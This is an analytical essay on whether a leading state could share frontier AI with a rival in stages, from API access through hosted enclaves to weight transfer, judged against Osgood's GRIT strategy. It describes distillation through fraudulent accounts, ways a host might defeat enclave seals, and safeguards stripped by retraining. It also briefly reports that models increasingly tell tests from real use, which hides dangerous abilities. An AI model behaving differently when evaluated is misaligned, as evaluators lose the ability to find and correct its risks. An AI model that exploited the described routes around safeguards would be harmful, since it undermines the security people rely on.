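# Sharing AI with a rival state in stages: from API access to hosted deployment to model weights

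## What does sharing AI with a rival in stages mean?

Staged sharing is an idea for managing competition between states over artificial intelligence (AI). A state whose developers have the most capable AI models (the leader) would let a competing state (the rival) use them, at first under tight control and later with less. The leader would take each further step only if the rival had behaved well at the last one. Today the United States is the leader and China the rival, though the reasoning would apply to any such pair.

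During the Cold War, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed GRIT (Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction), a strategy in which one side makes small, announced concessions and enlarges them if the other side reciprocates. Staged sharing applies this strategy to AI. A trained AI model is essentially a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Most of the difficulty arises because anyone with a usable copy of that file can run the model, alter it and copy it again at almost no cost.

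### One laboratory, three kinds of access

Suppose a state laboratory in the rival country is looking for new antibiotics. It wants a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, to read the literature, suggest molecules and plan experiments. The leader could meet that request in three ways.

With API access, the laboratory uses the model over the internet. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) Its chemists send a question to a data centre the developer controls, where the model runs and returns an answer. The weights stay in the data centre. The developer can vet the laboratory before opening an account, keep a record of its requests, refuse those that look like work on nerve agents, and close the account the same day if something goes wrong. The laboratory has to show a foreign company what it is working on. It can also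 save the answers and train its own model on them, which developers call distillation, so some ability can leak out even at this stage.

Under hosted deployment, a copy of the model runs at a site both states have agreed on, in the rival's territory or in a third country, behind technical and legal barriers against copying the weights. The laboratory could then keep its unpublished compounds closer to home. Engineers have partial designs for this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes hardware-locking, which certifies a model to run on a particular piece of hardware. It also describes a scheme in which the developer hands over an encrypted model but keeps the ability to encrypt the inputs, so every question must still pass through the developer. So far, people have used that kind of encryption mainly to protect private data.

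In a weight transfer, the laboratory receives the file containing the model's weights. It can then train the model further on its own test results and run as many copies as its computers allow, without telling anyone. Anyone it gives the file to, including the armed forces, can do the same. A licence does little to prevent that. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Meta, which published the weights of its models under terms that prohibited military use, but such use allegedly happened anyway.

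The laboratory's director would probably rank the three in the opposite order from the leader's security officials. It is risky to base a ten-year research programme on an account that the developer can close. More generally, *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) treats open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, as a hedge against losing access to closed ones. The leader's ability to cut off API access reassures the leader but worries the rival. Staged sharing tries to work around this conflict by starting with what the leader can tolerate and promising the rival something better later.

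### Why a leader would offer anything

The United States and China have not even reached the first stage, API access. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, both restrict access to their products in China. Some in China do seem to want more. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company confined it to the US government and a few dozen partner organisations. According to Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, a representative of a Chinese think tank then asked Anthropic's delegates at a meeting in Singapore to give Beijing access. The delegates refused. The request was not official, but the White House took it as a sign that Beijing would use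 any channel it could find.

One reason for a leading state to share AI with a rival is to weaken the rival's incentive to race. A state that expects to be shut out of a decisive technology has strong reason to build its own version as fast as it can and to take less care over safety. *The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, analyses a bargain meant to discourage this, using a mathematical model of a technology race in which some discoveries harm everyone. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in exchange the state that is ahead shares other discoveries.

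A leader's promise to pay its rival to stay out of the race is not credible. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the rival can no longer threaten to race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival can foresee this and refuses the deal at the outset. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the rival strong enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. But when the prize for coming first is high, sharing can prevent a race between leader and rival only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

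This result does not fit API access well. Access that the leader can cut off is like a payment, because once it stops, the rival has little left that would help it race. Stafford and Trager's reasoning supports sharing things the rival can keep, such as model weights, but staged sharing leaves these until last.

Whether sharing AI can calm a race depends on the kind of race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be so dangerous for both states that they face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so one round of goodwill changes nothing. In a trust dilemma, both would rather hold back, and each races only because it expects the other to. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, and evidence about the other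 side's intentions can decide between them. If that description is right, sharing in small, observable steps could help by providing such evidence. If either government believes it can win the race and survive it, the case for sharing in stages is much weaker.

Sharing might also make theft less attractive, but only to some users. A health ministry with a working account has little reason to steal the weights. An intelligence service still has a reason, because it wants to use the model without the developer's filters and records, which an account does not allow.

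Another motive is to obtain safety commitments. The leader could make the laboratory's access conditional on a promise that the rival's own developers will, for example, test whether their models can help with biological weapons, or protect their weights from theft. The leader might also benefit from the rival's safety research. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, noted in July that China's researchers may well produce the next advances in AI testing and safety, and that both countries would gain from sharing them.

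However, a Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary from May argues that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would relax its export controls on advanced AI chips in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. It points to official talks in Geneva in 2024, where the American side brought technical experts on extreme risks and the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. The objection concerns chips and does not carry over to every form of model access. The buyer keeps a chip or a file of weights after the promise lapses, but the leader can close an API account. The leader can therefore trade API access for a doubtful promise at much lower risk, though it should expect to get less in return.

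The wish for a settlement that the rival could accept is the motive for staged sharing that events in 2026 have strengthened most. In September, several heads of American AI companies called for slower development, which makes little sense for one country to do alone. But an agreement to slow down together tends to preserve each country's current position. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose addressing this obstacle with a threat, whereas staged sharing would be an offer.

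*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter settlement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research while preserving access to current, safe applications. The antibiotic laboratory could accept this if it already had a good model. If the best existing models were all American and closed to it, the halt would keep it at a disadvantage, and its government would want to know what it was getting in return.

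### Who has proposed what

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the idea of controlled access as a deliberate policy. Until then, debate among AI researchers had centered on which parts of their work to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane argued that this focus was mistaken, because a model is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use without seeing how it is built. A developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information private.

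Shevlane thought selective publication could not achieve this, because no amount of information permits only the good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive replies and so published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for the code online, in which case they could use it without restriction. Shevlane added that a donor cannot take information back or stop the first recipient from passing it on. For these reasons he preferred to keep models in the cloud, though he allowed that a developer could build some controls into a copy on the user's own machine. His account already contains the elements of all three forms of access, but it concerns developers and their users, and it offers structured access as an alternative to release. Staged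 sharing instead uses structured access as a step towards release, at least for one recipient.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes the reciprocal element. It discusses a "CERN for AI", a joint research project modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, and suggests that even adversarial countries could build trust in it by raising their investments "tit for tat". A participant that doubted the project's safety or security could withhold its money. In this proposal, countries increase their joint investment step by step, but nobody gets graded access to a finished model. The paper also mentions publishing weights once the risks look low, perhaps after better models have overtaken the one in question, but as a release to the public.

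Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closest to the sequence. He proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies form a partnership to train frontier models, and he describes two alternative ways to distribute them. The partnership could give users in member countries API access from the centre, or it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer access domestically. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection. Monitors would check that the licensed bodies did not copy the model or train dangerous abilities into it, so this option falls somewhere between hosted deployment and weight transfer as defined above.

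All of this is for allies. Belfield helped write the earlier analysis of a joint project, which included "tit for tat" investment by adversaries, but by September 2024 he considered a project shared by the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". He writes that including an adversary would pose "an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft". He would instead offer China information: redacted safety tests, inspections, and evidence that the partnership has no secret training runs. This is a serious objection to staged sharing from someone who has analyzed the closest comparable proposal, and it first becomes pressing with hosted deployment on the rival's soil.

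Other writers have proposed matching access to trust, though not with rival states in mind. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) sorts the information that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, might share with foreign partners. It places access to unreleased models in the category requiring the most trust, because leaks could reach economic competitors. If friendly institutes warrant this much caution, a rival warrants far more. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers keep a "staged-release playbook" under which only credentialed researchers could download the riskiest models.

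Texts that do address rivals tend not to cover sharing the models themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists benefit-sharing commitments as one possible way to reduce racing and leaves their design as an open research question. A *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which the newsletter Sinocism published in September 2026, focuses on crisis notification, technical exchanges and joint research where appropriate.

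Sharing AI with a rival in stages means giving it API access first, then hosted deployment, then the model weights, with each step conditional on the rival's conduct at the one before. As of October 2026, no published plan seems to propose this full sequence. It combines forms of access taken mainly from Shevlane and Belfield, reciprocity from Osgood and from Sastry and colleagues, and the bargain with a competitor from Stafford and Trager. No government or research group has defended the whole sequence, so there is no authoritative version to test.

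### Justified trust, and in time

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, rejected the comparison with Cold War arms control in September 2026. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press. A defender of staged sharing would reply that the stages are meant to build that trust. The first question is whether they can give the leader good grounds for trust, and not just friendlier relations with the rival. Suppose the antibiotic laboratory uses its account properly for a year. The leader has learned that the laboratory does antibiotic research, but much less about what the rival's armed forces would do with the weights. A government that planned to misuse the weights would have good reason to keep the laboratory's record clean until it received them.

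Trust may also come too slowly to matter. American officials long estimated that China's best models trailed the American ones by about six months, and some now say nine months or a year, according to Highload. Belfield expected even his partnership of allies to decide on each new stage only every one to two years. At that pace, a rival could well build its own equivalent of the model on offer before the second stage was due. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (2026) reports a forecast that a Chinese model will reach the level of Mythos in February 2027, less than a year after Anthropic turned down the request in Singapore.

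## What does each step hand over, and what can be taken back?

Whether staged sharing is worth the time it takes depends on how much each step gives the rival and how much of that the leader could take back if relations soured. Both depend mostly on where the weights are while the model is running and who controls the building that holds them.

### API access

The antibiotic laboratory's question travels over an encrypted internet connection to the provider's data centre, where software checks which account sent it. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained to spot forbidden requests, can screen the question before it reaches the main model. The main model then writes an answer, which software may check before it goes back to the laboratory. The provider can keep records, refuse requests and cap the number of questions per hour.

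Several companies may handle the laboratory's questions before they reach the model. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation for an encrypted service from the AI developer Cohere, notes that the firm supplying the computers can ordinarily read anything in their memory. The laboratory's pattern of use also reveals information. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses and the technical data attached to each request. It traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A state laboratory that signed up under its own name would be much easier to follow than these companies,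 which Anthropic says were trying to hide. A year of the laboratory's questions would show the leader which diseases and compounds it was working on.

The rival also cannot easily check what it is getting. In September 2026 three US agencies advised American providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, without telling the user, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The outlet pointed out that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A chemist, for example, could spend months on the wrong molecule. A rival government that read this advice would have reason to doubt the model's answers on anything important.

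A rival worried about losing access can point to the June 2026 cut-off of two Anthropic models. But a cut-off works best against users who are honest about who they are. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, yet it counted more than 16 million exchanges in the three campaigns. Resellers replaced each banned account with a new one, and one network ran over 20,000 accounts at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports a similar, later accusation involving nearly 29 million exchanges. These are Anthropic's own figures, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the September advisory, which named six Chinese firms, as an attack on China's AI development. If the figures are roughly right, the rival's developers already have a good deal of covert access, so official accounts, which the provider can watch, add less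 risk than they first appear to.

Closing a rival's account does not take back the answers already sent, and the rival can still train its own model on them, which is called distillation. How much ability this transfers depends on the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open model on worked answers from three commercial models. Its score on grade-school mathematics rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. On harder problems it reached 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers without the working. Some of the gain on the easier problems may come from the small model learning how to set out an answer. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that training on worked answers made models worse in most of its set-ups, though it used older open models as teachers.

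Defense One (2026) reported that an April 2026 White House memo accused China of distillation on an industrial scale, but also said the resulting models do not match the full performance of the original. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, a US official says Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work call it one factor among several. On this evidence, API access leaks selected skills, roughly in proportion to how much the rival uses it, but does not hand over the model itself.

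### Three versions of hosted deployment

Hosted deployment covers several arrangements, which differ in who can physically reach the machines.

The provider could run the site itself in a third country that both governments accept. This is technically close to API access, since the provider's staff still control the computers, and the differences are mostly legal and political. The rival's questions no longer go to the leader's territory, and the host government might object if the leader wanted to cut off service over an unrelated quarrel. This gives the rival only weak protection, because the leader can still give orders to a provider based in its territory. The leader has to trust the host country's police and courts, and its ability to keep the rival's spies out of the building.

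Alternatively, the provider could run the site inside the rival's borders. Its own employees would look after the machines, but the rival would control the electricity, cables, visas and police, and could threaten or bribe the staff. One remedy is to deny the staff access to the weights, so that they cannot hand them over even under pressure. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, cites Amazon's cloud division, which built its Nitro System so that its own operators cannot access customers' data. An outside party checked the design.

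The rival would probably prefer to own and run the machines itself and receive the weights in sealed form. It would then depend on the leader only for permission to unlock the model. Companies have a commercial reason to want something similar. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention placing models on customers' premises without sharing the weights with them. But a state that breaks the seal has much less to fear from the courts than a company, which can expect a lawsuit.

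All of these versions can use confidential computing. At a site the rival runs, it is the only safeguard against the host accessing the weights.

### How the seal works

The weights have to exist in readable form somewhere at the site. There are ways to compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that these methods were not yet mature enough for large AI models. Confidential computing confines the readable weights to an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), an area of a processor and its memory that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read.

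1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs the package before it leaves home. The package can then travel on any disk or cable, because it is useless without the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes such a package as inert until it reaches an approved enclave.
2. At the site, a machine starts an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system never holds, and switches off the debugging tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running program.
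3. While the enclave starts, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads, beginning with the start-up code. Any change to that software produces a different fingerprint.
4. The chip signs the fingerprints with a secret key built into it. Because the manufacturer vouches for that key, a developer on another continent can confirm that the report came from a genuine chip. This signed report is the attestation.
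5. The developer's key server, which stays in the leader's territory, compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can open.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them over encrypted links to the graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Questions go in and answers come out, while the weights stay inside.

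The approved software can include the developer's safety filters. If the host removes a filter, or adds a program that copies the weights out, the fingerprint changes and the key server does not send the key. The developer can also issue keys that expire after, say, a day, and end the service by not renewing them. A short expiry lets the developer withdraw the model faster, but it gives the leader the same power to cut off the rival that made API access unattractive to the rival.

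Until recently, GPUs were an obvious gap in this chain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which GPUs ran models about 12 times as fast as ordinary processors, when most enclaves protected only the ordinary processor. It also cites a study that found unencrypted data passing between the two. Size was another problem, because a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills about a terabyte, more than a single GPU can hold today. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still named the lack of support for several GPUs at once as the central limitation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described systems that protect several linked GPUs together and encrypt the connections between them. The GPUs release the keys for a session only after attestation has passed. Running a very large model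 inside an enclave therefore looks feasible now, but the question remains how well the enclave protects the model from the people who own the machine.

### When the host owns the hardware

Commercial confidential computing normally involves three parties: the model's owner, the user, and the operator of the machines. At a rival-run site, the rival is both user and operator, which undermines the design because it relies on the operator's promises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the operator must guarantee, for example, that the secret key behind the attestations has not leaked. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that cloud companies must protect the hardware against physical attack, which is why chipmakers and cloud companies develop these products together. Customers can reasonably ask Microsoft or Google for these assurances, but the leader would have to ask the government it is worried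 about.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that enclaves are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from a chip's power use or the timing of its operations. The owner of a machine can measure both for as long as it likes. The paper also notes that engineers cannot update the cryptography built into a chip, so if someone breaks it, the only remedy is new hardware. It concludes that enclaves on AI chips still need research and development before governments could use them to check compliance with rules or treaties.

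Others see confidential computing as necessary without claiming that it is enough. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights, and the top two are meant to withstand leading hacking groups and the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at those levels where it is available, but also requires that the enclave resist physical attack and that auditors check the code inside it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks the technology fourth in importance on its agenda for the field and argues that protection must cover every stage at which the weights or users' data could leak. For example, weights could leak from a carelessly stored backup even if the enclave itself were secure.

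Some newer proposals would tie the weights to a particular machine or place. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes work that links an attestation to evidence that the machine is a specific registered one in a secured data centre. That would expose a swapped machine at a provider-run site, but at a rival-run site the rival's own people would be securing the data centre. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licences that bind weights to one device. This stops the host from moving or copying the package to a second machine, but the host can still attack the licensed machine.

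Attestation also depends on trust in the manufacturer. The leader could hardly accept a report signed by a chip from the rival's factories, because the rival's government could order the manufacturer to sign false reports. A site in China would therefore need chips from a maker that Washington trusts, such as Nvidia, but Beijing would have to worry about what an American company might have built into them.

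*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that attestation works best alongside institutional and cryptographic checks. At a site run by the rival, those checks might be resident inspectors, a register of every machine, and a rule that broken machines go back to the provider unopened. Without such a rule, the rival could report a machine as faulty, take it to a laboratory and work on it in private. The leader would notice only that one machine had stopped sending attestations. It might still believe the seal was intact and approve the next step on that basis.

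Still, the enclave has to protect the weights only while they are worth stealing. If the rival's best models trail the leader's by nine months, an enclave that holds for a year is probably enough, because by then the rival could match the model with its own work. There seems to be no public estimate of how long an enclave would resist a determined state that has the machine. Until there is one, a cautious leader would have to assume that running a model at a rival-run site will eventually give the rival the weights, after an unknown delay.

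### If the host seizes the site

There seems to be no published study of a state seizing a sealed AI site, so we have to use the site's design to infer what would probably happen.

Suppose the rival's soldiers enter a provider-run site in its capital. The disks hold only encrypted weights, which are useless to them, but the enclaves on the running machines contain the readable weights and the key. If the staff manage to cut the power, the working memory soon loses its contents and the key server will not issue a new key. If the soldiers keep the power on, they can use the model until the current keys expire. Meanwhile, their engineers can attack the live enclaves without interference, and only the hardware's defenses would protect the weights.

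This window would be shorter if the machines erased their keys whenever they lost contact with the provider. But the antibiotic laboratory would then lose its model every time a cable failed, and the rival might reasonably complain that the service was no more dependable than API access.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data helps against a thief on the network, but much less against soldiers in the building. At a cap of one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take almost twelve days to leave, which gives the provider time to notice. But if the enclave fails, someone holding the machine can read its memory on the spot without sending anything out.

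The leader would know about a seizure within hours and could stop all further sharing. It would have no such warning of slow, secret work on a machine the rival already operates, which makes that work more dangerous in this respect.

### Who sees the questions

Confidential computing can hide the user's questions from the provider as well as the weights from the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as separate goals that one system can meet. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts, with about 70% confidence, that by mid-2027 both OpenAI and Anthropic will offer services in which the provider cannot read users' questions. A rival would surely ask for the same protection.

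Red Hat argues that attestation must work both ways, so that the user can also check the machine before sending it anything. If the agreed fingerprint covered the model as well as the program that runs it, the rival's laboratory could confirm that it was using the promised model rather than a quietly weakened one. That check would address the worry about altered answers better than any promise from the provider.

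Anthropic caught the distillation campaigns by looking at who was asking, how often and for what. If the questions sent to a hosted model are private, the leader loses that evidence, and the rival's developers could collect training data with less risk of detection than over an API. Hosted deployment could therefore leak more ability through distillation than API access does, even if the weights never leave the enclave.

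A compromise seems possible in which the approved software applies the filters and usage limits inside the enclave and reports only totals to the leader, such as the number of refused requests. The number of chips at the site would also limit how many answers it could produce. Both governments would have to inspect the software beforehand and agree on every update, and each update would give one side a chance to insert hidden code.

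### Weight transfer

The leader gives up its remaining controls over a model as soon as it delivers the weights. Besides retraining and copying the model, the rival can study how it works inside, run it without an internet connection and use further training to remove the safeguards, which according to *Beyond the Binary* takes minimal cost and effort. Even a well-meaning user can weaken the safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once anyone may download a model, the developer can no longer see how people use it, make them install a fix or close the model again. Z.AI, one of the Chinese firms in the September advisory, helped write that framework, so the point is not only an American one. If the leader transfers the weights to a single government instead of releasing them publicly, the rival might guard the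 file for its own advantage, but the leader could not check that it did. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and alter, which keeps out small groups but would hardly stop a state. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers can miss dangerous abilities before release. If one comes to light after the transfer, the leader can withhold the next model but cannot recall this one.

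### How unequal the steps are

A simple calculation helps to compare the steps. Let *L* be the leader's loss if the rival holds an unrestricted copy of the weights. Let *d* be the share of that loss that distillation would cause anyway, and *p* the chance that the rival extracts the weights from a hosted site while they still matter. The leader's expected loss is then:

- *dL* under API access
- *dL* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* under hosted deployment
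- *L* after a weight transfer

Moving from API access to hosted deployment adds *p*(1 − *d*)*L* to the leader's expected loss, and then transferring the weights adds (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. The final step therefore adds more risk than the one before it whenever *p* is below one half. Suppose distillation accounts for a fifth of the loss (*d* = 0.2) and the chance of extraction is one in ten (*p* = 0.1). API access then creates an expected loss of 0.2*L*, hosted deployment adds 0.08*L*, and weight transfer adds 0.72*L*. Nobody has measured *d* or *p*, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the final step remains the largest over a wide range of values.

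The risk depends heavily on the version of hosted deployment. At a provider-run site in a third country, *p* is probably low. At a rival-run site it could exceed one half, in which case the largest jump comes when the sealed machines are delivered, and the later weight transfer mostly hands over what the rival could already have taken. The calculation leaves out the effect of private questions, which would also raise *d* at a hosted site. A leader that wanted its risks to grow gradually would start with provider-run sites and leave rival-run ones until just before weight transfer, if it allowed them at all.

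| | API access | Hosted deployment | Weight transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival gains | Answers, and the skills its developers can distil from them | Use of the model closer to home, possibly with private questions | A permanent copy to run, retrain and pass on |
| What the leader can observe | Accounts, questions, answers and patterns of use | Whether approved software is running; the questions only if both sides agree | Nothing, unless the rival allows inspections |
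| What the rival can observe | The answers, but not whether the provider has altered them | Which software and model are running, if attestation works in both directions | The weights themselves and everything the model does |
| How fast the leader can withdraw | The same day for a known account; covert users come back | Provider-run site: the same day, unless the host seizes it. Rival-run site: when the current keys expire | Never; it can only withhold later models |
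| Worst loss | Selected skills, through large-scale distillation | The weights, through a seizure or a secret attack on the hardware | The full model without safeguards, in military use or in the hands of others |

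## What is GRIT, and has it worked?

Osgood designed GRIT so that no single step could seriously harm the side taking it. The last step in staged AI sharing, handing over model weights, might do such harm, so the reasoning behind GRIT and its record don't automatically apply.

### An arms race in reverse

Osgood started from the way governments deliberately escalate conflicts. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), he described a government that acts without waiting for agreement, provokes its opponent into a stronger reply, and escalates gradually, hoping the opponent will be the first to reach the limit of the risk it can bear. Osgood proposed using the same method to lower tension. One side would take small conciliatory steps without waiting for agreement and invite the other to respond. Each good response would make a slightly larger step safe. In his 1962 book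 *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which the magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes at length, he called this an arms race in reverse.

Osgood's reasons were mostly psychological. He thought people in a conflict sort the world into a good "we" and a bad "they", and judge the same act differently depending on who does it. Sending troops to a friendly country on the other side's border seems prudent when we do it and outrageous when they do. A friendly gesture from the enemy does not fit this picture, so people tend to explain it away as a trick. Osgood also held that anxiety makes people fall back on their strongest habits, so they are least able to see a way out when they most need one. On this account, one generous offer achieves little, because the other side can dismiss it more easily than a long series of clear and consistent ones.

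Osgood was already explaining the idea to audiences in 1961. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a Harvard student newspaper's report of one talk, he defined a unilateral initiative as a peaceful act that "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". He mentioned an exchange from earlier that year, after Soviet forces had shot down an American RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft. Moscow returned the survivors, and Kennedy repeated that U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union had stopped. Osgood said the two countries' press coverage of each other then changed markedly.

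In GRIT, unlike in negotiation, one side acts before the two have agreed on anything. Distrust can prevent the two sides from agreeing on terms, and without terms neither does anything that might reduce the distrust. Osgood described GRIT as "more like courtship than marriage", but he thought it could give negotiation momentum.

GRIT also differs from tit for tat, in which a player begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Two players using tit for tat can retaliate against each other for a long time after one misunderstanding. A government using GRIT would defend itself against an attack, but it would keep taking conciliatory steps of about the same size if the other side merely failed to respond.

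### The rules

Osgood's 1962 book set out ground rules, and he later revised them. The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that a list of ten from 1980 puts much more weight on protecting the side that moves first, in case the other side takes advantage. The ten rules he printed in 1983 are, in paraphrase:

1. Keep the ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack.
2. Keep the ability to meet a conventional attack with a suitable conventional response.
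3. Match the risk of each step to how well the other side has reciprocated. If it has not, continue with steps of about the same risk.
4. Vary the field and the place in which the steps occur.
5. Make it plain that the purpose is to reduce tension, and do not mix the steps with threats.
6. Announce each step in advance, as part of a deliberate policy.
7. Invite the other side to reciprocate in some form, but do not demand a particular response.
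8. Carry out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything.
9. Continue for a considerable time, even without reciprocation.
10. Make each step as unambiguous and as easy to verify as possible.

The seventh rule rests on Osgood's belief that reciprocating voluntarily softens an opponent more than anything else does, and a government that follows orders has not acted voluntarily. An exact demand also implies a threat if the other side refuses.

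The eighth rule commits a government to act whatever the other side does. To keep this from being reckless, Osgood argued that the government should announce a step only after determining that it would be safe even if the other side did nothing in return.

The later list omits Osgood's 1962 rule that each initiative should be unpredictable until it is announced, so that the opponent cannot foresee its field, place or timing. A published three-stage plan would break this rule.

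### Where staged sharing departs from GRIT

API access fits the rules fairly well. The leader keeps the weights, so it gives up little of its ability to respond to bad conduct. It can announce when it will open accounts, open them on that day and keep them open for years at about the same risk. Starting with the antibiotic laboratory would also follow Osgood's advice to begin where tension is lowest and work towards the sensitive areas.

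The tenth rule calls for verification, but at this stage the rival cannot easily check that it is getting honest answers. The American agencies' advice to secretly alter the answers given to suspected distillers is also hard to reconcile with the fifth rule. Osgood thought threats and promises destroy each other's credibility, so a government that mixes them loses the benefit of both. The leader need not abolish its export controls on chips before offering anything, since Osgood's first two rules allow a government to maintain its defenses. But if it tightened those controls in the same month as it opened the accounts, the rival would probably discount the offer.

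Hosted deployment can satisfy the tenth rule better than API access does if attestation works in both directions. The risk depends on who runs the site. A site run by the provider in a third country adds modest risk beyond API access, while a site run by the rival may amount to giving the rival the weights later.

Weight transfer breaks the third rule on any plausible reading. In the illustrative calculation above, it added nine times as much to the leader's expected loss as hosted deployment did. Osgood allowed steps to grow as the other side reciprocated, but wanted the relative risk to stay roughly constant. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), summarises the strategy as a series of steps small and reversible enough not to endanger the side taking them. If the other side did not respond, the first side could undo them with little loss, whereas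 the leader cannot undo a weight transfer.

It might also break the first rule, depending on the model. Giving away a model that is good only at chemistry would not affect the leader's nuclear forces, but an unrestricted copy of a model like Claude Mythos Preview might help the rival attack the computer networks those forces depend on.

All three steps also fall in a single field, whereas Osgood wanted variety, partly so that a government would not weaken itself too much in any one place. He also feared that steady pressure in one field would limit the opponent's options for reciprocating. A rival with weaker models cannot easily reciprocate by offering its own. In a proper GRIT campaign, access to AI would be one initiative among many.

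There is also a conflict between promising the later steps and keeping them conditional. The rival has more reason to accept API access, and to behave well while using it, if it expects hosted deployment and the weights to follow. But if the leader announces a date for the weight transfer, the eighth rule requires it to deliver even if the rival has given nothing in return. If the leader announces only the first step, it stays within the rules but offers the rival only an account that a foreign company can close. The leader could compromise by promising the weights on condition of specified good conduct, but this would make the offer much more like a contract than like GRIT, and would lose whatever benefit comes from the rival responding voluntarily.

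### The laboratory evidence

Psychologists have tested GRIT mainly with the prisoner's dilemma, played over many rounds. *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship* (Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1978 review of the empirical studies by the psychologist Svenn Lindskold, which suggested that following Osgood's rules builds trust between partners and then leads to cooperation.

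*Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981) tested different ways of announcing cooperation. Forty-eight people played 30 rounds against a simulated partner that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After round ten, some participants received a handwritten note saying in effect "If you cooperate, I will". Others received a GRIT-style note saying that the partner was going to cooperate because that was how both would earn the most points. A third group received no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the GRIT-style note increased it more, particularly in the last ten rounds, when the partner always cooperated and was easiest to exploit.

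The message behind staged sharing, "behave well and we will give you more," is much closer to the note that the experimenters found less persuasive. The leader might accept the weaker effect in exchange for more protection, and probably should when model weights are at stake.

The partner in that experiment was a fixed program, so it could not be provoked, tempted or frightened. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a conciliatory partner, but not whether a real partner would remain conciliatory. Yamagishi and colleagues report six studies in which real people played each other. They wanted to separate how much a player entrusts to the other player from how that player treats what the other has entrusted to them. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma combines the two.

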